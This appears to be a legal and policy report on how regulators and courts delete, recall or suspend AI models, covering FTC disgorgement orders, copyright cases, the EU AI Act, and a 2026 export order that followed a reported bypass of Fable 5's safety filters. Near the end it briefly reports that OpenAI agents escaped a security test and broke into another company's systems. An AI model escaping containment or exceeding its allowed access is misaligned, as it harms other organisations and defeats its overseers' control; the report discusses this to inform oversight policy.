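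| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, March 2022 | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without their parents' consent | Models developed in whole or in part from the children's data | 90 days |
| Ring, June 2023 | Failed to keep home-camera videos private and secure | Models that Ring could reasonably identify as built from videos its staff had reviewed and labelled | 90 days, unless technically infeasible |
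| Edmodo, June 2023 | Collected schoolchildren's data without valid consent | Models developed in whole or in part from that data | 90 days |
| Rite Aid, February 2024 | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as criminals | Models derived in whole or in part from customers' photos and videos | 45 days |

Four similar orders followed. The antivirus company Avast had sold its customers' browsing data after claiming that its products would block online tracking. In 2024 it agreed to pay $16.5 million and to delete the data and any models or software based on it. The location-data broker X-Mode had to delete "any model, algorithm or derived data" made from certain location records, unless it got people's consent or made the records anonymous or harmless. Orders against two more brokers, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, used similar language.

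Most of these orders set no minimum share of unlawful data, so one unlawful photo in a million would be enough to require a model's deletion. Wilf-Townsend criticises this as a "no bad bytes" rule.

### What the companies actually lost

The orders have severe terms, but most of them fell on companies with little left to lose. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*. In its *Final Order*, the FTC granted an unopposed motion, so the case was not a settlement, though lawyers often call it one. The company had to swear that it had deleted everything and name everyone it had shared the data with, but it is unclear who at a bankrupt company would have done either.

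Edmodo, which ran online classrooms, had suspended its US operations while the FTC was still investigating, as the law firm Willkie noted. The U.S. Department of Justice announced a $6 million penalty but suspended it because Edmodo couldn't pay. In the WW case, there may have been no model to delete. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the FTC never alleged that the companies had trained anything on the children's data, and that nobody had identified a model to delete. The $1.5 million penalty probably hurt the companies more than the deletion order did.

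Everalbum is the best-documented case. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete the photos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete its models, along with the embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) of users who hadn't consented to them. By then it had closed its photo app, and it later renamed itself Paravision. In its compliance report a year after the order, Paravision stated that it had confirmed every deletion to the FTC on time and that the face-recognition technology it was selling had not been trained on anything from the app. The training images came from public datasets, from employees who had agreed, and from suppliers who were supposed to have obtained consent.

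If that account is right, Everalbum lost its old models but stayed in the face-recognition business with new ones. JD Supra noted at the time that the company also paid no damages or penalties. This is a reasonable result for a data-based order, because the company stopped profiting from the photos it had misused. But almost all the evidence comes from the company, and the FTC's agreement to publish the report was unusual enough that Biometric Update reported it in *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*.

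Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, was an operating business with products to protect, and it got gentler terms. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) required it to delete only models that it had identified, or reasonably could identify, as coming from the videos in question. If deleting a model was "technically infeasible", Ring's chief executive could instead swear to that, name the model and explain why. Erasing a file is rarely difficult, so the exception was presumably meant for models built into other software or already running in customers' homes. Ring made the first judgment about which models the order covered and which it could delete.

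The FTC brought a case over Amazon's Alexa voice assistant at the same time but did not make Amazon delete its existing models. The agency alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings to train speech recognition and had misled parents about deleting them. WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon's Alexa and Ring Divisions for Violations* (2023) adds that Amazon allegedly failed to apply users' deletion requests to location data in secondary storage and kept using those data to improve its products. The order barred Amazon from building or improving models with recordings it was supposed to have deleted, but the existing models kept anything they had already learned from those recordings.

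Alexa looks like a stronger case for deletion than WW, because Amazon allegedly did use the recordings for training. The most likely reason for the lighter order is that deletion would have disrupted a product used by millions of households and destroyed speech models that had presumably learned mostly from lawful recordings. The FTC also didn't order Facebook to delete its face-recognition technology in 2019. Google, Facebook and Amazon, which had the most valuable models in these cases, all kept them.

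### Whether the FTC has the power

No statute mentions model deletion. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, based the remedy on the agency's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law" (quoted in Mintz, *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, 2024). The FTC has pursued deletion in two ways. It issued its own orders to stop unfair or deceptive practices by Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum and Avast, and it asked a federal court for an injunction against Ring under section 13(b) of the FTC Act.

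The first route gives the FTC considerable discretion. In *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), the Supreme Court held that courts should not interfere with the agency's choice of remedy unless it has no reasonable relation to the unlawful practice. An order to delete a face-recognition model built from photos that users thought they had withdrawn should pass that test easily, but an order to delete a large language model because a few thousand of its billions of training pages were unlawful would be harder to defend.

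Nobody has made the FTC defend either. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up its right to challenge the order in court. Ring did the same, and so did Edmodo in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023). A judge signed some of these orders, but judges don't hear arguments against terms that both sides want. By 2025, Wilf-Townsend could find no court that had ruled on the remedy. Companies can have many reasons to settle besides thinking they would lose, so the settlements are weak evidence of what the law allows.

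The main legal threat to the second route is *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The FTC had won about $1.27 billion from a payday-lending business under section 13(b), but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. The section allows a "permanent injunction", which the Court read as a power to stop present and future violations, not to make companies return money from past ones.

*AMG* probably does not apply to deletion orders. A deletion order does not require the company to pay anything, and it stops the company from using the model in future, which is the purpose of an injunction. The decision also concerned only section 13(b), so it did not affect the FTC's own administrative orders. But the name "algorithmic disgorgement" is unhelpful here, because disgorgement means taking back past gains. If the FTC defends deletion on that basis, a company can reply that the Court has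 ruled it out. The FTC would do better to argue that the company is still using what it wrongly took.

### The FTC's retreat since 2025

The FTC's orders against Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics became final on January 13, 2025, a week before the administration changed. The agency has shown much less interest in deletion since then. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that a $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney required no deletion. It also quotes Commissioner Mark Meador, who said in March 2026 that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Meador kept "all options" open but wanted a remedy to solve the problem at hand.

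In December 2025 the FTC also set aside a 2024 order that had barred Rytr, a company with an AI writing tool, from offering a service for generating customer reviews. The order was a narrow one that withdrew the service because of its use. *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* (Ensor and Feldman, 2026) reports that the agency concluded the case had unduly burdened AI innovation.

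On the day Meador spoke, the FTC released a settlement with the dating site OkCupid. In 2014 OkCupid had given user photos and demographic data to Clarifai, a face-recognition company in which some OkCupid executives had invested. The settlement barred OkCupid from misrepresenting its privacy practices but ordered no payment or deletion. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of anything, then deleted the material anyway. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted 3 million photos. Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on them.

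Clarifai would not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. Pressure from Congress and the press may have achieved as much as an order would have. But that was probably not much twelve years after the photos changed hands, because a face-recognition model from 2014 would have been obsolete by 2026.

The most recent case is a proposed settlement with the location-data broker Kochava in May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026) reports that it would stop the company from selling data tied to sensitive places without people's consent. The settlement also includes a schedule for deleting data at regular intervals, as Willkie describes.

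### Copyright law and the power to destroy copies

Others have begun asking for deletion too. Texas sought it from Meta under a state biometric privacy law, and copyright owners have sought it from AI developers. Copyright owners have an advantage because section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act explicitly lets a court, in its final judgment, order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies. The court can order the same for plates, moulds, film negatives and other articles "by means of which such copies" can be reproduced.

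A model could fit that wording in two ways. The weights might be a copy, if a court finds that they contain the work in a form a machine can reproduce. Or they might be an article for making copies, like a printing plate, if the model reproduces the work when users ask for it. Ordering the destruction of the training files is much easier, because they are ordinary copies of books or articles. A court that finds the copying unlawful can do so without deciding how the law classifies weights.

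In its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023, The New York Times asked the court to destroy all GPT and other language models that incorporate its work, together with the training sets. It says the companies copied millions of its articles, while OpenAI maintains that training is fair use, the American copyright exception for certain unlicensed uses. Roberts (2026), in *Disgorgement & Destruction*, asks how a court could dismantle a model in which unlawful material is mixed with lawful learning, and suggests that the aim of such demands may simply be to force negotiations. That seems plausible, since the newspaper would gain nothing directly from the destruction of GPT models, but OpenAI might pay a great deal to avoid it.

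Courts have been reluctant to act before they settle the question of fair use. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers asked a federal court in California to stop Anthropic from training future models on their lyrics while the case went on. The judge refused in March 2025, partly because the publishers had sued over about 500 songs but wanted an injunction covering far more, with no clear way for Anthropic to identify them. The publishers also hadn't shown that they would suffer harm that money couldn't repair, as the usual test for an injunction requires. A court that won't restrain future training on these grounds is unlikely to order the destruction of an existing model at the same stage.

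The largest copyright settlement with an AI developer also left the models intact. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had used for training, including millions downloaded from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The ruling had left the authors with a strong claim over the library but almost none over the model weights, which helps explain why the settlement required Anthropic to destroy only the files.

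### Whether the weights are a copy

If a model's weights contain copyrighted works, the model itself may be an infringing object that a court can order destroyed. Otherwise, a rights holder who wins can usually expect money and the destruction of the training files. In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions, within a week of each other, on whether weights contain copyrighted works.

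In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty dropped its claim about the training of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court in London accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an "article" under the relevant statute. But it held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights, though shaped by training on images, did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal.

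The Munich Regional Court took the other view in a case brought against OpenAI by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. Simple prompts could get ChatGPT to produce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that holding them in the weights was reproduction. It found that Germany's exception for text and data mining did not apply, because the exception covers copies made for analysing works, not lasting copies inside the finished model. The court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement, disclose information about its use of the lyrics and pay damages, and it refused OpenAI's request for a six-month grace period. The judgment was open to appeal.

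The two courts disagree less than they appear to. On the evidence in the London case, the model did not store the pictures, while the model in the Munich case reproduced nine sets of lyrics nearly intact. A court could accept both findings and conclude that weights are a copy only of what the model has memorised. The US Copyright Office took roughly this position in a draft report of May 2025. It saw a strong argument that copying the weights can infringe copyright where the model can produce output substantially similar to its training examples.

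If memorised works make a model file an infringing copy, the natural order is to destroy the whole file. Nine song lyrics might come to only 3,000 words in a model trained on trillions, but they are spread through the same file as everything else the model has learned. Section 98 of the German Copyright Act rules out destruction when it would be disproportionate and requires courts to consider other people's legitimate interests. It also lets a rights holder ask for surrender of the copies instead, for a payment no higher than the cost of making them. For GPT-4, which cost an estimated $78 million to train, that payment could be very large for a claim over nine songs.

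### Clearview AI and orders from abroad

Clearview AI, a New York company, has collected tens of billions of photos from the internet and sells police forces a tool for finding a face among them. Regulators in several countries have ordered it to delete the data it holds on their residents. Its case shows that such orders can be hard to enforce when a company is unwilling to comply and has no assets in the country for the regulator to seize.

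In 2021 Australia's privacy regulator gave Clearview 90 days to destroy the images and numerical face descriptions it had collected from people in Australia. Clearview challenged the decision, then dropped its appeal in 2023. A year later the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, decided that pursuing the company was not worth spending more public money, although the order still stood. Three Canadian provinces also ordered deletion in 2021. Clearview had stopped selling in Canada by then and argued that it couldn't tell which faces belonged to people there. In December 2024 a British Columbia court upheld that province's order.

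Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and ordered deletion. France gave the company two months to comply, and in 2023 it demanded another €5.2 million because Clearview had sent no proof of compliance. The Dutch regulator fined the company €30.5 million in 2024 and said it was considering whether it could hold the directors personally responsible. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the Netherlands or the EU and that European data-protection law did not apply to it. In the United Kingdom, a tribunal overturned the regulator's order in 2023 on the ground that the regulator had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025.

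By then the Australian order was four years old, and there was no convincing public evidence that Clearview had carried out any of the European ones. Suspending access would not have helped much either, because Clearview had few customers left in these countries. Most of the orders covered photos and face descriptions, not the network that turns a photo into a description, so even full compliance would have left Clearview with a working face-recognition model and a smaller set of faces to search.

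In the United States, where plaintiffs could reach the company through the courts, a federal judge in Illinois approved a more unusual class settlement in March 2025. It gave people whose faces were in the database a 23% stake, then worth about $52 million, in Clearview. The stake is worth something only if Clearview does well, so the people who objected to the database now have a financial interest in the company's success.

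### Rite Aid and harm in use

Rite Aid is the only FTC case above in which the main complaint was about what a system did to people. Its stores used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and false matches led staff to follow customers, ban them or call the police. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, most of the failures the FTC listed were careless ones. Rite Aid hadn't tested the system's accuracy, enforced image-quality standards, trained its employees properly or checked whether errors were more common for some groups.

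The deletion clause covered only customers' photos and videos and the models derived from them. Rite Aid had to delete its own copies and, within 60 days, find third parties that had received the images and tell them to do the same, according to HIPAA Journal. The instruction to third parties also covered algorithms developed from the images, according to the FTC announcement. These requirements applied whether or not a model had made any false matches.

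Suppose a supplier trained a recognition model on 10 million photos of faces bought elsewhere, and Rite Aid loaded 50,000 photos of suspects for it to compare with people entering its stores. Comparing faces doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting the 50,000 photos would leave the faulty model unchanged, and the supplier could sell it to another chain. If the supplier had added ten of Rite Aid's photos to the training data, the clause would cover the whole model, even if those photos had nothing to do with its errors. Because the clause defines the model by the data used to build it, it is too narrow in the first case and too broad in the second.

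The five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of face recognition in its stores and online was the part of the order that addressed the harm. Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, so the ban mainly prevented a return to it. The ban would have worked just as well without the deletion clause, but deleting the photos also stopped anyone from reusing a list of people whom Rite Aid had wrongly marked as suspects.

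A court that wants to remove a model because of what it does can copy some terms from the FTC's orders, particularly the fixed deadlines and the exception for evidence needed in other lawsuits. It would have to identify the model by what it did, such as producing the false alerts, instead of by its training data, and bind whoever holds the weights. It would also need evidence that deletion prevents harm, which the FTC never had to produce in a data case.

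## Powers to take a harmful or dangerous model out of use

To take a model out of use because of what it does, officials have mostly had to rely on powers written for cars, medical devices, personal data or exports. Nearly all of these powers are preventive. They let an official stop something that might hurt people, often before anyone knows who was to blame for harm already done. Sanctions for past harm follow a separate procedure and are usually fines.

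| Power | Who decides | What they must find | The company's chance to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a driverless-car permit (California) | Department of Motor Vehicles | The cars are unsafe for public roads, or the company misrepresented their safety | Hearing after the suspension |
| Stopping and recalling a medical device (US) | Food and Drug Administration | A reasonable probability of death or serious harm to health | Hearing within 10 days of the order to stop, before any recall |
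| Withdrawing or recalling an AI system (EU AI Act, article 79) | National market-surveillance authority | A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and a breach of the Act | Normally at least 10 working days to respond first; courts afterwards |
| Withdrawing or recalling a general-purpose model (EU AI Act, article 93) | European Commission | The step is necessary and appropriate | The same right to respond first; EU courts afterwards |
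| Banning the processing of personal data (EU) | National data-protection authority | A breach of data-protection law, at least on a first look in urgent cases | Courts afterwards |
| Requiring an export licence (US) | Commerce Department | A national-security risk, as the department judges it | None beforehand; very limited court review |

### Suspended permits and recalls

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, with immediate effect. It found that the cars were unsafe for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise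 had not shown it video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this.

The suspension protected other pedestrians, and penalties followed a year later. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator over incomplete crash reports and $500,000 to prosecutors over a false one. The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million. Cruise corrected the fault with an update to 950 cars, and nobody ordered it to destroy its driving software.

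California could act quickly because Cruise needed a permit. Companies do not need a permit to offer a language model in the United States, and an executive order of June 2026 expressly declined to authorise a licensing requirement for new models, as Perez notes.

A regulator can order a recall even if the product never needed a permit. If the hospital's triage tool counts as a medical device, which is not obvious for software that only sorts letters, the Food and Drug Administration could order its maker to stop supplying it and tell hospitals to stop using it. That order would cover the tool but not the general-purpose model underneath, which would stay available to everyone else. A recall may also leave the product itself in use. When the federal regulator recalled two million Teslas in 2023 over their Autosteer feature, every car stayed on the road and an over-the-air update added warnings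 and restrictions.

Aviation has the best-developed version of this power. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people but before investigators had established the cause. It let the planes fly again 20 months later, after specifying the changes each one needed before returning to service. Perez looked for similar provisions in forty AI laws, policies and company frameworks. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified when it could restart.

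Courts can block a shutdown order that is too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. An order to withdraw all of a developer's models because one of them gave dangerous medical advice would be open to the same objection. The ruling gave the drillers little relief, however, because the department issued a second order to the same effect, and an appeals court held that this was not contempt.

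### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general power to take dangerous AI off the market. Under article 79, a national market-surveillance authority must investigate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaches the Act, the authority must require the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't, the authority can ban the system in its own country. Other member states must then follow, unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months.

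Under the Act, "withdrawal" means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, so it stops new sales but doesn't end the use of systems that customers already have. "Recall" means getting the system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. The authority would have to order a recall to stop a hospital from using a triage tool it already has.

The procedure can be slow. Suppose the tool handles 400 referral letters a week and wrongly sends 1% of them to the back of the queue. If the company gets ten working days to respond and fifteen to comply, the tool would wrongly delay another 20 patients over those five weeks. An authority can skip the hearing in an emergency. Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use if it has reason to suspect such a risk, so the hospital ought to have switched the tool off before the authority finished its work.

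Article 79 applies only when there is a breach of the Act, but article 82 lets the authority require a company to remove the risk from a high-risk system that complies with the Act and is still dangerous. This power is the closest the Act comes to liability without fault, though it is purely preventive.

The European Commission is responsible for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Article 93 lets it request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and can make any resulting promises binding. A provider that refuses a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is probably enough to make it comply.

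The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, although providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties. Under the original timetable, article 79 also applies from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing most duties for high-risk systems, in many cases to December 2027. Until those duties apply, an authority can't find a breach of them, so article 79 is mainly useful against practices that the Act bans.

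The AI Act has no provision on deleting weights. But under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which also applies to AI systems, authorities can require that a product be destroyed or made inoperable. In principle, that might be a power of use-based deletion. An authority would still have to show that destruction was proportionate, which would be hard if a recall protected the public equally well.

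### Data-protection bans

Before the AI Act existed, Italy's data-protection authority had forced AI services offline. EU law lets data-protection authorities ban a company from processing personal data, and a chatbot can't operate without processing what its users type.

The authority used this power in February 2023 against Replika, a companion chatbot, because of risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In late March it gave OpenAI an urgent order over ChatGPT, citing a data leak, no legal basis for collecting training data, inaccurate statements about people, and no age checks. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. In December 2024 the authority separately fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal.

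In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to stop processing Italians' data. Days earlier, the authority had asked what data the company collected, and DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The order applied only to the company's processing. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, so people in Italy could still run that model on their own machines.

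These bans were quick, and the one on ChatGPT led to changes within a month. But they are poorly suited to dealing with harm caused by a model's use, because the legal question is always about personal data. The worry about Replika was what it said to vulnerable people, and a chatbot that gave equally bad advice but handled personal data properly would be much harder to ban this way.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

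Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5, for the public, had filters that diverted requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut off access for foreign nationals. It disabled both models for everyone within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern behind it.

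A report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's filters prompted the control. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and imposed the control as a last resort when Anthropic refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass.

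Anthropic's account became a little less reassuring over the month. The company first mentioned only the discovery of known flaws. By June 30, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters, it acknowledged that the model had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. In its post on restoring access, Anthropic still described this as routine defensive work. The government never disclosed a specific finding that would settle the matter, and nobody has pointed to a victim. The order was therefore a measure against future danger rather than a sanction for harm.

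### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter itself covered foreign nationals everywhere. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

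It is unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Releasing a model's weights would fit this rule well, but users of a hosted model never receive the weights. The department's earlier rules treat cloud computing as a service outside the controls, and they don't count the mere possibility of access as a release, as the Harvard Law Review points out.

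The deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though engineers can work backwards from one to something like its source code. This weakens a reply the department could make, which is that foreign rivals can use a model's answers to train a copy, a process called distillation.

Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible and suggests a different route, which is to treat particular answers, such as working attack code, as controlled information. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was in dispute. A control limited to the weights would have had a firmer legal basis, but it would have excluded Anthropic's foreign researchers but none of its foreign customers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export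 control, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

A court may never decide the question. The Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the statute under which courts normally review federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer whose platform relied on Fable 5, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The department lifted the order a week after Legion sued, so there was little left for a judge to block.

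### How the order ended, and what people made of it

In late June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Besides training its new filter, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on protocols for future models. Fable 5 returned on July 1, with use capped at half the normal weekly limits for the first week, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

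The best defence of the order comes from Loveless, who argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that if officials believed foreigners could unlock hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. Aviation regulators did much the same with the 737 MAX, but they acted after two crashes and published both their order and the conditions for flying again. Commerce acted on a disputed demonstration, by confidential letter, under rules that state no test for lifting the licence requirement.

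Even supporters of AI oversight objected to the order. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "least answerable instrument" the government had. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who found the move "baffling". The government was loosening controls on chip sales to China while cutting off allies who used Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems. CEPA, a policy institute, thought the order had hurt the people defending against cyberattacks.

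Others suspected that the new order was retaliation. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' comparable models. These facts don't prove a bad motive, but when an agency doesn't have to publish a standard or its evidence, outsiders can't easily tell a safety measure from retaliation, and even a company with a good safety record can't be sure it won't receive such an order.

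### Proposals for a shutdown power

Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute. One candidate for such a statute is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only in certain emergencies.

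Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the emergency the sponsors have in mind is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a security test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Under the loss-of-control definition, the bill would probably not have covered the June dispute, where the worry was about people misusing Fable 5, not about Fable 5 acting on its own. The hospital's triage tool does take risky actions that nobody intended, but a slow run of delayed referrals is very different from the emergencies the bill is meant to address.

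Lieu is the new chair of the House Democratic caucus. In late November he wanted the bill passed before the new Congress begins in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September giving a working group two months to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws and to consider whether developers must be able to shut down their models. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the advice two developers sent. Anthropic's letter of October 15 proposed that independent evaluators report risks to the state's attorney general. Under the proposal, if the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, a court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company, or further work on it. OpenAI's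 recommendations, sent five days later, backed shutdown controls and auditors working inside companies but did not support court orders to block models.

Anthropic also warned that a law focused only on shutdowns could give false comfort, and it has circulated a draft federal bill with a similar role for the Commerce Department. The company has an obvious interest in having a judge hear its side before anyone switches off its models, but the proposal could still be right, because a judge would have had to ask for the evidence that the June letter left out.

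The usual objection to courts is that they are slow. Perez describes two ways American safety law has dealt with this. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, so the Labor Secretary has to ask a court to do it. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order for up to 60 days when going to court first isn't practicable. A short agency order that lapses unless a court extends it looks like the better model for AI. But 60 days would be too long, because the Fable 5 dispute lasted only 19. A limit of about a week would have forced the government to present its evidence while the models were still off.

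None of these proposals appears to include deletion, but California once considered it. Early versions of SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest models, would have let a court order a developer to delete a model and its weights in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The version the legislature passed no longer mentioned deletion. It still allowed injunctions in general terms, and it added penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. California instead passed SB 53 in 2025, which relies on fines of up to $1 million per violation.

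### What injured users and Florida have asked for

People who blame chatbots for deaths and injuries have mostly asked courts for damages and safer products. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Her complaint also raised algorithmic disgorgement, but on the ground that models had been built with children's data. Two Texas families went further that December and asked a court to take Character.AI offline until the company showed that it had fixed the dangers. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, asked for damages, age checks, parental controls and a requirement that the chatbot end conversations about self-harm.

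No judge has had to decide whether to take Character.AI offline. The company stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families, including Garcia's. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that few people still chose it.

Private plaintiffs have particular difficulty obtaining such orders. Under *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a person who asks a federal court to forbid future conduct must show that the conduct is likely to harm them again. A parent whose child has died can claim damages for the death but may struggle to meet this requirement. State attorneys general are better placed to seek withdrawal because they can sue on behalf of the public.

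Florida's attorney general has used that position. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state asked a court to bar OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. The suit accuses the company of spurring young people to violence and other crimes. The development restriction would apply to models that don't exist yet, which a court may find harder to connect to the harm alleged in the complaint. The ban on offering ChatGPT to minors would leave it available to adults.

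### How often anyone is forced to withdraw a system

Companies and agencies usually drop harmful systems without a binding order. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms, from chatbots to police software. The owners had abandoned 24 of the systems, most of them by choice. That isn't a success rate for complaints in general, because the researchers picked well-documented cases in which people were already calling for the system to go. Some owners gave up within days, but when a court or government agency had to force them, it always took much longer, often years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts to get a settlement over an algorithm that had cut their clients' care budgets.

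Compulsion was also rare in the 1,060 incidents that Xiao and colleagues examined. Companies were involved in 39 of the 47 decisions to discontinue a product, feature or dataset, and government bodies in about six. Another 121 cases involved removing content or recalling a product, 97 of them involving companies and 20 involving government bodies. Some of those bodies were using the AI themselves, so probably fewer than 20 of these actions were compelled.

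Companies that withdraw a model voluntarily are often under pressure from journalists, lawsuits or a regulator's questions. Oregon's human services department likewise halted a tool for screening child-welfare calls, without being ordered to, two weeks after a critical news story and a senator's inquiry. It probably would not have stopped that month without that scrutiny.

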